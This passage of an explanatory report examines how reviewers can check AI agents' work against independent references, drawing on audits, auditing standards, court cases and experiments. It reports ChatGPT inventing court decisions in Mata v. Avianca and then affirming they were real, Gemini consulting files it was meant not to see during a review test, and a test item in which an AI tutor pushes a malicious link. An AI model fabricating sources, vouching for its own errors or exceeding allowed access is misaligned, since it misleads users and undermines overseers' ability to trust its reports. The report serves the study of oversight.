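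Warnings in the prompt helped a little. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. A checklist that named the exact flaws cut the influence of impossible statistics on Opus 4.5 by 0.39, but it also cut the influence of valid ones by 0.18. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems slightly harsh, since the checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics more than that of valid ones for Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. It increased trust in the impossible statistics for two of the other models. Writing such a checklist also requires already knowing what is wrong with the source.

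The researchers also examined the internal activity of two openly available models. When a model read a claim alone, this activity distinguished valid from impossible statistics with a score of about 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. When the same claim appeared in the thread, the score fell to between 0.52 and 0.56.

So a flaw in a source will often pass into the answer, and then into the work of a reviewer who weighs the sources together as the model did. But this flaw was visible in the evidence, and the models could find it when they looked at one source on its own. Human reviewers might also do better by judging each source before comparing them, although the experiment didn't test people. Even when looking at one source at a time, the models rarely caught another planted flaw, a p-value lower than the test could produce. The best of them found it 23% of the time. Because the researchers planted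 every flaw, the experiment doesn't show how often real sources are wrong.

### Audits of answers in the wild

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters), had journalists check AI answers against what they knew to be true. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%, a significant sourcing problem in 31% and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the share of problem answers in the BBC's own results had already fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

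For sourcing, the journalists asked whether the cited source supported the claims. For accuracy, they asked whether the answer was factually right and whether its quotations matched their sources, so the accuracy rating also measures support to a small degree. The gap between 31% for sourcing and 20% for accuracy doesn't mean that most problems lie between the source and the answer, because the sourcing figure also includes answers with no source at all, and Gemini dominates it. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three together.

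Individual answers reveal more about causes, and the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) collects many of them. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had accurately reported a CBC story from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. A reviewer who compared the answer with the story would have approved it, unless the story's date made them doubt it. ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was the current Pope, although he had died and the source it cited named Leo XIV. A reviewer could have caught that error by opening the source.

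Some answers contained both kinds of error. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical radio segment as news and altered a quotation from it. Someone with the transcript could correct the quotation and still accept the satire as evidence. The EBU gives only one or two examples of each type of failure, which is too few to calculate what share of errors came from bad sources.

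The rate of significant problems, excluding sourcing, varied with the subject of the question. The journalists found such problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Sources on a fast-moving story go out of date quickly, so evidence errors are probably more common on such stories. The start date of a supplier's production line is more like the death toll than the number of host countries. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, so they hardly ever declined to answer because the evidence was poor.

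*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, had a similar aim. Every day for ten weeks, Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions and scored the replies against the staff's own answers. Many replies were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures or policies as current, and sometimes presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. An outdated answer could come from an old government page or from a chatbot ignoring a newer one. The fact-checkers didn't need to know which, because they were judging whether the answers were true.

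### Truth, support and the missing measurement

| Measurement | What the judges compared the work with | Failures that began in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | The paper under review | At least 17 of 19 for a reviewer with only the log, none for one with the paper |
| Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | The paper under review | 54 of 150 |
| Si and colleagues | Labels based on Wikipedia | About 11% to 27% |
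| Wang and colleagues | The test's answer, for whether a run failed | 8 of 95, or 20 with faulty tasks |
| EBU, sourcing | The cited source | Not traced |
| EBU, accuracy | Journalists' knowledge of the facts | Not traced |
| Full Fact | Fact-checkers' own answers | Not traced |

The last two columns show a gap in the evidence that is a problem for everyone in the dispute. The researchers who traced errors to their origin used a fixed document or a prepared answer, which left little or no room for a false source. The journalists and fact-checkers checked whether answers were true, but did not trace the mistakes to their origin. Adding up the shares in the table would therefore be meaningless, and the low ones are probably underestimates for work that depends on press releases, news and company databases.

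A company's own records can understate or overstate the share of errors that come from the evidence. In the invented example where 40 of the 100 errors come from the evidence, the first reviewer catches 42 reading errors and 2 evidence errors, so the reviewer's list of corrections would suggest a share below 5%. Of the 56 errors that get through, which customers or colleagues might report later, 38 are evidence errors, or 68%.

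To better estimate the share of mistakes that come from the evidence, the company would have to pick memos at random, check them against something outside the agent's evidence, and trace each mistake to where it entered. With 100 traced mistakes and a share near 29%, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a share of 10% from one of 50%, but not 25% from 33%.

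## Which independent references reviewers could consult

A company that checks its memos against a source outside the agent's evidence has to choose that source carefully, because it can repeat the same fault, as the controller's altitude reading did.

### A test of independence

A reviewer can test a possible reference in three steps. They first name the fault they suspect, such as a mistake in the press release about the second production line. They then trace where the item in the memo and the reference each came from. Finally, they ask whether the fault would make both wrong. If it would, the reference can't reveal it.

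Suppose the reviewer finds a third newspaper article reporting that the second line is running. It has the same quotation from the sales director as the first two, so it almost certainly comes from the same release. A mistake in the release would make all three articles wrong, so the third adds no evidence that the line is running.

Whether a reference is independent depends on the fault the reviewer suspects as well as on the reference. If they suspect that the agent's query dropped some orders, a new query on the same database is an independent reference. It isn't one if they suspect that the warehouse typed in the wrong delivery dates, because both queries would return the same wrong dates.

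The choice of reference also depends on how the error might have arisen. If the supplier's press office misread an internal schedule, a call to the sales director will probably expose the mistake. But if the supplier's managers wrongly believe the line is running, or want customers to believe it, the sales director will repeat the claim. The reviewer then needs someone who doesn't rely on the supplier's account, such as the firm installing the new furnace.

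Tracing articles to their sources often leaves doubt about whether they are independent. Assume again that each source is right nine times out of ten, and that the line is as likely to be idle as running before anyone reads about it. One article reporting that the line is running makes the odds 9 to 1 that it is. A second, fully independent article that agrees would make them 81 to 1. But suppose there is an even chance that the second article is a copy, which would agree with the first whether or not the line is running. The second article then agrees with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the line is running, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it is idle. Its agreement multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7, which raises them to roughly 16 to 1. Even a one-in-ten chance of copying cuts the factor from 9 to 4.8.

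Reviewers can use this test only once they suspect something, and nothing in the memo hints at the March shutdown. To find it, they need a reference that could show them things they didn't ask about, such as a whole document or a conversation with someone who knows the plant.

The table applies the test to the memo. The costs are rough guesses for a memo of this size.

| Reference | What it could reveal in the memo | What it still shares with the agent | Cost |
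|---|---|---|---|
| The whole annual report | The March shutdown | The supplier as author | An hour's reading |
| A fresh search | News that the second line is late | The web, including the press release | Ten minutes |
| An official register | The second line's real start date | Possibly the supplier's own filings | A small fee |
| A new query on the raw orders | The 40 cancelled orders | The order database | An hour for someone who knows databases |
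| The purchasing manager | The 40 cancelled orders | Perhaps the same newspapers | A phone call |
| A visit to the plant, or January's delivery | The idle line | Almost nothing | A day's travel, or a month's wait |
| A second reviewer of the log | The one-year pay deal | All the shared evidence | Half an hour |
| Another AI model given the log | The one-year pay deal | All the shared evidence and much of its training | Very little |

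### The original and the fresh search

The original document behind an extract is the reference closest to the agent's evidence. Reviewers can use it to find passages the retriever missed, sentences that chunking cut in half and wording that changed in the extract. Any mistakes the author made will still be there, so the press release behind the two articles will still give the wrong date.

A fresh search goes further, and fact-checkers search differently from other educated people. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge unfamiliar websites: ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford. One task was to assess an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that paying Danish wages would raise food prices and cost jobs in the United States. The site described itself as a project of the Employment Policies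 Institute, supposedly a nonpartisan research body. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels was behind both the site and the institute, but neither website mentioned it.

All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the firm, compared with six of the historians and 40% of the students. The fact-checkers took three minutes and 25 seconds on average, and the historians who succeeded took six minutes. The difference was mostly in where they looked. The fact-checkers left the article after an average of 37 seconds, opened new tabs and read what others had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. Most of the historians stayed on the page much longer, and three never left it.

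Another task compared two similarly named groups of children's doctors, one with 64,000 members and the other a small splinter group with strong views against homosexuality. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the references under the splinter group's article, many of them to real journals, and several trusted the article more because of them. A citation after each sentence of an AI memo reassures readers in the same way, but it doesn't show that the memo is reliable.

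Searching elsewhere doesn't guarantee an independent result. One historian tried to find out who ran minimumwage.com by searching for its name, and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added "conservative?" and got another such page. A reviewer who searches for the memo's sentence about the second line will probably get the two articles that the agent found. The reviewer would do better to search for words the agent had no reason to use, such as the town's name with "foundry" and "delay", or the names of the supplier's other customers.

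One of the successful fact-checkers also relied on less evidence than it might appear. She found a page on SourceWatch, a website about lobbying, that quoted a New York Times reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign of an office. She followed the citation to a radio network's story, which included the same reporter's account. The two outlets agreed only because both relayed one reporter's visit. Her conclusion was still sound because the reporter had gone to look, and one reliable original source is better evidence than any number of copies of an unreliable one.

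The groups were small, and the researchers chose websites with a hidden sponsor or agenda, which lateral reading is good at finding. Lateral reading would help less with the supplier memo, because a reviewer who looked up both newspapers would learn that they are respectable but not whether the press release is wrong.

### Records that someone else keeps

Auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer than reviewers of AI work, because the managers whose accounts they check also supply most of the records. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1105* sets the rules on evidence for audits of public companies. In general, *AS 1105* treats evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. It also treats evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained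 indirectly, and original documents as more reliable than copies.

The PCAOB also warns that obtaining more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality, so a third newspaper article would not fix the weaknesses of the first two.

A newer rule covers documents much like those in an agent's log. Companies often give auditors electronic documents that came from outside, such as a customer's order. The document has an independent author, but the company could have changed it before the auditor saw it. Under the rule, which PCAOB (2025) applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, an auditor has to understand where the company got the information and how it kept and processed it. The auditor then has to test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should prevent changes. A news article in an agent's log has also passed through several programs,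 any of which may have shortened it, so a reviewer can apply the same rule by opening a few of the articles at their source.

The IAASB, which writes the auditing standards most other countries draw on, is still revising its own standard on evidence. It proposed a new version in August (IAASB, 2026), and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final version for the last quarter of 2027.

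An official register might contain an independent record of the second production line. Suppose the bank that financed the new furnace has registered its claim on it, and the entry gives September as the installation date. The bank's lawyers wrote that entry from the loan agreement, so a careless press office could not have affected it. The supplier's own filings in the same register are weaker evidence because they come from the company that issued the release, although a false filing usually has legal consequences that an optimistic press release does not.

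Checking a register can also keep a strict reviewer from deleting a true statement. For example, the body that issued the supplier's ISO 9001 certificate can confirm it in a few minutes.

Register entries lag behind events, and many of the facts in a memo, such as how punctual a supplier is, appear in no register.

### Starting again from the raw data

The punctuality figure has to come from the manufacturer's own orders, and the PCAOB's auditing rules make a useful distinction here. Recalculation means checking arithmetic, while reperformance means independently repeating a procedure that company staff carried out first.

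Recalculating the memo's figure doesn't reveal the error, since 192 divided by 200 is 96%. Rerunning the agent's query doesn't either, because it returns the same 200 orders. To get an independent answer, a reviewer has to go back to the question of how many orders the company placed and how many arrived by the agreed date, then write a new query that starts from the table of orders and includes orders with no delivery record. That query returns 240 orders, which gives a rate of 80%.

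A reviewer who can't write queries can check samples instead. PCAOB tells auditors to test a company's information for completeness as well as accuracy, and the two need different samples. If the reviewer compares 20 of the agent's 200 orders with the delivery notes, all 20 will match, because the missing orders aren't in the list being sampled. To test completeness, the reviewer can pick 20 order confirmations from the purchasing department's email and look for each one in the agent's list. The list is missing one order in six, so the chance of finding all 20 is (5/6)²⁰, or about 3%. Even ten confirmations would reveal a missing order about 84% of the time.

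All of these checks depend on the manufacturer's records. If the warehouse regularly enters late deliveries as on time, the new query will count them as on time too. The supplier's dispatch notes or the haulier's records would be a better reference for catching that error.

### Asking someone who knows

A person with direct knowledge can answer questions that no register covers and mention things the reviewer didn't think to ask about. But some of what they say may be secondhand. For example, the purchasing manager who remembers the cancelled orders may have only read about the second line in the newspaper.

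PCAOB's *AS 2310* sets detailed rules for confirmation, in which an auditor writes directly to a third party to verify something in the accounts. The auditor has to either do this or read the information directly in the outside party's own records for cash that others hold for a company, such as a bank balance, and for most money that customers owe it. If neither is feasible for customers' debts, the auditor can instead use documents that the company received from outside, such as shipping papers.

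Several of the rules would work in an office with little change. A request can state the figure and ask the other party to agree, or leave the figure blank for them to fill in. The PCAOB says the blank form may produce more reliable evidence, though fewer people return it because it takes more effort. A reviewer of the memo should ask the purchasing manager "How many of our orders arrived on time?" rather than "Is 96% right?"

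An auditor generally can't rely solely on requests that ask for a reply only if the other party disagrees, because silence is weak evidence. Many offices make this kind of request when they circulate a memo asking colleagues to speak up if anything looks wrong. A spoken reply on its own also counts as no reply, so an auditor would want the purchasing manager's answer in writing.

The auditor also has to control the communication by choosing what to confirm, sending the request and receiving the answer directly. They may use a go-between, but not one whose safeguards the company could override. If a reviewer asks the agent to email the supplier and summarise the reply, the agent becomes the go-between in a check on its own work. The reviewer can get the phone number from the company's own supplier file instead of the memo with no extra effort.

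Finally, the auditor has to consider whether the person answering is biased. The supplier wants an order for 60,000 castings, so its sales director is a poor judge of whether it can deliver them. Another customer or the haulier has less reason to be optimistic. For a similar reason, the PCAOB does not let auditors base a conclusion only on what the company's own staff tell them.

These are rules that a profession with long experience of unreliable records has settled on. They aren't experiments, so they don't measure how many errors each procedure catches.

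### Going to look, or waiting

A visit to the plant provides evidence almost entirely independent of the agent's. A visitor can see whether the second line is producing castings, whatever the release and the newspapers reported. The PCAOB cautions that observation covers only the moment of the visit and that people may behave differently when they know someone is watching. A supplier expecting a buyer on Tuesday could run the line that day and leave it idle for the rest of the week.

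Actual deliveries are harder to check in stages. Reviewers can't learn about March's delivery from January's, and by the time all the deliveries have been made, it's too late to choose another supplier. Companies can still use outcomes to improve later memos. A purchasing department that keeps its memos can compare last year's with what suppliers then delivered and learn how far to trust the memos.

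### A second reviewer, and a chatbot that vouched for itself

A 2023 court case shows how a check can appear independent of the work without being so. In Roberto Mata's injury suit against the airline Avianca, his lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to find precedents for a reply to the airline's argument that Mata had sued too late. ChatGPT invented several court decisions. According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply under penalty of perjury without reading any of the decisions it cited.

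LoDuca, the second reviewer, testified that he had looked at the text for flow and large grammatical errors, and that he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed text that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca signed that filing too. One of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins with a claim over one man's death and then describes another man who missed a flight because of overbooking. Castel remarked that the opening passages alone would have shown that it made no sense. In this case the shared evidence contained the clue, so a second reader who read it would have added a great deal.

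Schwartz's other check was to ask ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were real and that he could find them in the main legal databases. He gave contradictory accounts of when he asked. He first implied that the answers had misled him, but later claimed that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he was already suspicious. Either way, the answers could not have settled whether the cases were real, because ChatGPT's suspected tendency to make up cases would affect its answers about them as much as the cases themselves.

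Independent references were readily available. Avianca's lawyers searched for the decisions and reported that they couldn't find most of them. The court also ran its own search. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* found no party of that name in its electronic records, which go back to 2010, and the published volume has a different case at that citation. Schwartz himself had looked for the full decision and failed to find it, but he supposed it was unpublished or hard to access, and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up".

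He had consulted an independent reference and then discounted it, much as the captain discounted the terrain warning. An auditor in his position would have had to do further work, which the PCAOB requires whenever evidence from two sources conflicts. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

### Another AI model

Many companies have one AI model review another's work, which costs so little that they can do it for every memo. How independent the reviewer is depends on what it shares with the first model.

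The least independent option is the same model in a new conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, including programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had the same model look for them. The model found 27% of the errors in a fresh session with only the finished piece, 28% when asked once in the session that had the production history, and 23% when asked a second time in that session. The fresh session was clearly better than asking twice in the old one after accounting for false alarms, but not significantly better than asking once.

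A model from another company may make some of the same mistakes as the model being checked, especially if both are highly accurate. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 publicly available models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. They found that the more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

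The measure has to allow for chance, since two very accurate models will agree most of the time. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will get the same result on 82%. The simplest version of the measure subtracts this 82% from the actual agreement and divides by the remaining 18 points. If the two models get the same result on 91% of questions, the score is 9 / 18, or 0.5. When both models are equally accurate, this score equals the correlation r in the formula for how often an agent and its reviewer miss the same fault. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by also taking into account whether two models chose the same wrong answer and how confident they were.

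In a second test, which bears more directly on review, nine models judged whether other models' written answers were correct, using only their own knowledge. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

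All of these models are now old, and the comparison of errors relied on multiple-choice tests, which are very different from a supplier memo. Goel and colleagues also found a correlation but did not establish causation. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, whereas theorists had attributed the shared failures of Knight and Leveson's programs to difficulty. The trend was stronger among models that developers had trained further to follow instructions.

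A small experiment by Zietsman (2026) suggests that an outside reference matters more than a different developer. Four AI reviewers from three model families each checked five short programs five times. Each program was ordinary code with one planted mistake that broke a professional convention. One broke the medical coding rule that an external cause of injury, such as a fall, cannot be the main diagnosis. All four reviewers missed this every time. Another program swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught the mistake in all five runs, but Anthropic's Claude declared the swapped figures correct every time.

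Automatic tests written from the conventions caught all five mistakes. The comparison favors the tests because their author knew where the mistakes were, and Zietsman calls the results only directional. In the experiment's first run, Gemini opened the files containing the conventions, which were on the same computer, before it answered. Zietsman had to block its access and start again, because a reviewer that could look up the rule was no longer reviewing from the program alone.

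For the supplier memo, a reviewer could give the table of orders to a new session of the agent's own model and ask how many orders the company placed. That session would be more likely to find the cancelled orders than a rival developer's model that has only the tool output.

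## Whether reviewers gain from outside information

A reviewer who phones the purchasing manager about the cancelled orders gets information the agent didn't have. This should improve the review, but the reviewer still has to give that information enough weight when all the other evidence supports the memo. Theorists have worked out when people in this position do worse than they expect, and several experiments have given people information that an AI lacked.

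### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person and an AI who estimate the same unknown quantity. Each has some of the cues from the same pool and averages them to make an estimate. Each cue is noisy but right on average. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

Averaging more cues gives a more precise result, where precision is one divided by the variance. Suppose the person and the AI each average 40 cues. Each cue has a precision of 0.1, so each average has a precision of 4. Suppose also that what everyone knows beforehand has a precision of 1. Without the AI, the person's expected squared error (the average squared gap between estimate and truth) is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20.

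The person then sees the AI's estimate and shows correlation neglect, treating it as evidence separate from their own. They weigh everything as if the total precision were 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. For this case, the formula that Amin and colleagues derive gives an expected squared error of

1/9 + 8λ/81

The error would be 1/9 if none of the cues overlapped, and the overlap adds the rest. The table compares the total error with that of someone who knows the overlap and allows for it perfectly.

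| Overlap λ | Error with correlation neglect | Error with perfect use of the AI | Error the person with neglect expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.192 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.111 |

At an overlap of 0.9, the AI's estimate stops helping the person with correlation neglect. At an overlap of 1, they do slightly worse than with no AI, because they count the same evidence twice and move too far from their starting point.

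Double counting reduces accuracy only slightly here. Most of the rise in error comes from the overlap itself, since even a perfect user learns nothing from an AI that has only the user's own cues. But the person expects an error of 0.111 at every level of overlap, and when the overlap is 1 the actual error is nearly twice that.

A reviewer who has only the agent's full log has an information overlap with the agent of close to 1. They read 192 and 200 in the tool output, calculate 96%, and find 96% in the memo. The match barely improves their estimate, but they sign off with far more confidence than the evidence justifies.

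In the same model, giving this reviewer another 20 cues that the AI lacks raises the precision of their own information from 4 to 6. Their error then falls from 0.210 to 0.157, even if they keep double counting the AI's estimate. If they stop double counting but get no new cues, their error falls only to 0.200. Doing both brings it to 0.143. In this example, the new information reduces error about five times as much as removing the bias.

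Overconfidence does more damage when a decision depends on whether a probability crosses a threshold. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags it is 83.1%, which may be enough to start treatment. But if the doctor and the AI always flag the same patients because both react to the same feature on the X-ray, the chance after two flags is still 6.5%. A doctor who assumes the flags are independent may treat a patient who probably does not have the disease.

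A better AI may not reduce the overlap. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap depends mostly on the field of work, because a stronger AI draws more cues from the same accessible pool, and the person already has about the same share of the additional cues as of the earlier ones. The overlap can change if the pool grows or if people look at different information, which a reviewer can choose to do.

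The model's cues are right on average, so it leaves out evidence like a false press release, the worst evidence in the supplier memo. If the reviewer and the agent shared a false cue and the reviewer counted it twice, the reviewer's estimate would move further from the truth.

### A photograph the AI could not see

An online experiment on house prices gave some people information that an AI lacked. The AI estimated each price from the street, the city, the floor area and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Of the 101 people in the final data, 53 had the same facts as the AI and 48 also had a photograph of each house. For each of 15 houses, people made their own estimate, saw the AI's, and then adjusted it as well as they could. The average house price in the data was about $703,000.

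| Average error | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| People adjusting the AI's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |

The people with photographs did significantly better than the AI. The others did only slightly better, and that difference could be chance. This is fairly direct evidence that people gain from outside information, even though people working alone were much worse than the AI.

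The people with photographs would have cut the AI's average error by $61,970 if they had always kept the closer estimate, their own or the AI's. They achieved 45% of that reduction, while the people without photographs achieved 34% of a smaller possible reduction. Those with photographs also lost about $12,800 of accuracy per house, mostly by moving away from AI estimates that were already better than theirs. The photographs did not reduce this loss.

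The 45% figure is a reason to lower estimates of how much an outside reference would help a company. In the invented example of 100 errors, the reference revealed 60% of the remaining evidence errors and was worth paying for once evidence errors made up about 29% of the total. If reviewers acted on only 45% of what it revealed, the 60% would fall to 27%, and the break-even share would rise to about 50%. House prices are a rough guide at best, though, because people can easily give a photograph too little weight, but a reviewer can hardly do the same with a list of 40 missing orders.

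### Telling people what the AI lacks

People may not know which of their information the AI lacks. Researchers who observed staff at a child-abuse hotline found that the staff heard things in phone calls that their risk-prediction software couldn't use, but were unsure what information the software had. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it helps to tell people which information the AI lacks.

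In one experiment, 664 people estimated house prices from eight facts per house. They also saw an AI's estimate, which was based on only five of those facts. The AI lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each, and then estimated 12 more without feedback. One group received no hint about the missing facts. Another read a single notice about them before practising. The third group also saw the notice beside every house, with the three facts highlighted.

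All three groups' estimates were more accurate than the AI's, by about $17,800 per house on average. Constant reminders led experienced house-hunters, who otherwise tended to set the AI's estimate aside, to combine it with the missing facts. But the estimates did not become significantly more accurate. The single notice made less experienced people's estimates worse, and constant reminders seemed to prevent this.

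Holstein and colleagues think the reminders may have added little because people discovered the gaps on their own. With eight facts on the screen and the true price shown after each practice house, participants could learn that the AI undervalued houses with good finishes. In the written comments, 80% of participants mentioned using at least one of the missing facts. Reminders could matter more to people who review memos, because they rarely get such feedback and an agent could have missed any number of things.

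The result for inexperienced people also suggests that a general warning can backfire. A notice at the top of every memo that the agent "may lack relevant information" is like the single notice. A line beside the on-time record saying that the query left out orders with no delivery record is closer to the reminders beside each house.

One participant who had read the single notice wrote that the AI's predictions "did not help my own predictions at all" because they were missing information. Ignoring an estimate because it lacks three of eight facts also discards the other five. A reviewer who learns of the cancelled orders could likewise dismiss the whole memo, including its correct figure for spare capacity.

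### Radiologists with the patient's history

Experts often have information that software lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists used such information in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The study first appeared in 2023, and its AI was an older program that reads only chest X-rays.

The radiologists always had the X-ray. Depending on the case, they also had the AI's estimated probability of each condition, the patient's history, both or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can settle questions the image leaves open. For example, an opaque patch on an X-ray might be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the most likely explanation, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

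With the history, the radiologists' estimates moved 4.0% closer to the correct diagnosis. The researchers defined "correct" as the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. Those specialists also had the history, which may have favoured radiologists who had it, but the results held under other definitions of "correct".

Seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them and their estimates moved 18.3% closer to its predictions. The probabilities helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but made the radiologists less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgment and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86%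 of the radiologists.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with those of someone who combined the evidence correctly, and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also made the error in the model by Amin and colleagues, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own although both came largely from the same X-ray. With only the first mistake, the AI would still have helped, because giving good advice too little weight still moves an estimate in the right direction, but double counting can push it past the right answer.

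On these results, most patients were better off if either the radiologist or the AI decided alone than if the radiologist decided with the AI's help. That conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more patients would benefit from AI assistance if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

The 4.0% is modest for information that doctors consider essential, but it is an average over all patients, and in many cases the history probably added nothing to a clear X-ray. Outside checks on memos will probably follow the same pattern, greatly changing a few memos and leaving most as they were.

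### Questions the AI got wrong

Reviewers matter most when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 420 people with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, on general-knowledge, reading, reasoning and deception-detection questions. Unlike in most of the experiments on supplied evidence, people could search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on those tools exclusively.

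The researchers then picked the questions on which the model was least confident and gave them to new groups with two kinds of help. One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, the model split each question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. People answered the rest, and the model then wrote the final answer. The results below cover 122 questions.

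| Share of answers correct | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| The AI's two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions from the AI | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's answers helped people a lot when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain of 5.3 points could easily be chance (p = 0.213). People adopted one of its suggestions in 61% of those cases and were right 22.0% of the time when they did, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. When they rejected the suggestions, they were right 28.9% of the time.

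So being allowed to search did not make people good at catching the model's errors. But the questions were very hard, and the participants were not experts in the subjects. People who had no help correctly answered fewer than one in five of the questions that the model got wrong.

Searching seems to have helped when people could tell what to look up. In a set of fact-finding questions, people were right and the model wrong on 12. All 12 needed only one lookup, such as finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The model did better when a question required several linked facts. Splitting those questions into separate lookups raised people's accuracy on the hardest of them from 45% to 55%, compared with 30% for the model alone.

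The same method got every final answer wrong in the three sets of deception questions, which asked people to judge whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, on topics such as weeds and how to keep cats away, and none about the tutor's behaviour.

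Something similar could happen to a reviewer who gets a list of the memo's claims and a budget for outside checks. If the agent wrote the list, the agent also chose what the reviewer would ask about. The reviewer could call the right independent sources about every item and still never ask when the supplier's furnaces close for maintenance.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The results from Shi and colleagues suggested that reviewers may be less independent once they have seen the AI's answer, so a company could ask them to judge before they see it. Xu and colleagues also cite 2021 research by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that making people think harder before they accept an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance.

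The newer experiments offer less support for judging first. In the house-price experiment with photographs, everyone made an estimate first, so there was no comparison group, and they still achieved less than half of the possible gain. In the radiology study, 35 of the radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Another 33 read each case both with and without the AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Agarwal and colleagues pooled both groups to estimate the radiologists' mistakes, and found that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence. The study was not designed to compare judging first with judging later, but a first judgment evidently did not eliminate double counting.

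Judging first may not prevent double counting, because in the model by Amin and colleagues the person always has their own estimate before the AI's arrives, and double counts anyway. It keeps the reviewer's reading separate from the agent's, but both may rest on the same evidence. A separate reading is enough to catch the misread pay deal. But a reviewer who works out 96% from the tool output before opening the memo will find that the memo agrees, and may trust the figure more than someone who only skimmed the memo, because the reviewer and the agent seem to have reached it independently.

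Judging first may also make people stubborn. Xu and colleagues found that people rejected a correct suggestion on some of the long reading questions, apparently because they had formed a strong opinion when they first read the text.

Reviewers could deal with the 96% better by writing down the source of their figure along with the figure itself. Two figures labelled "order database, on-time query" plainly count as one piece of evidence. In a related proposal, Amin and colleagues suggest designing screens that separate what is new in an AI's answer from what the person already knew. Neither idea has been tested yet.

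### Whether reviewers look outside

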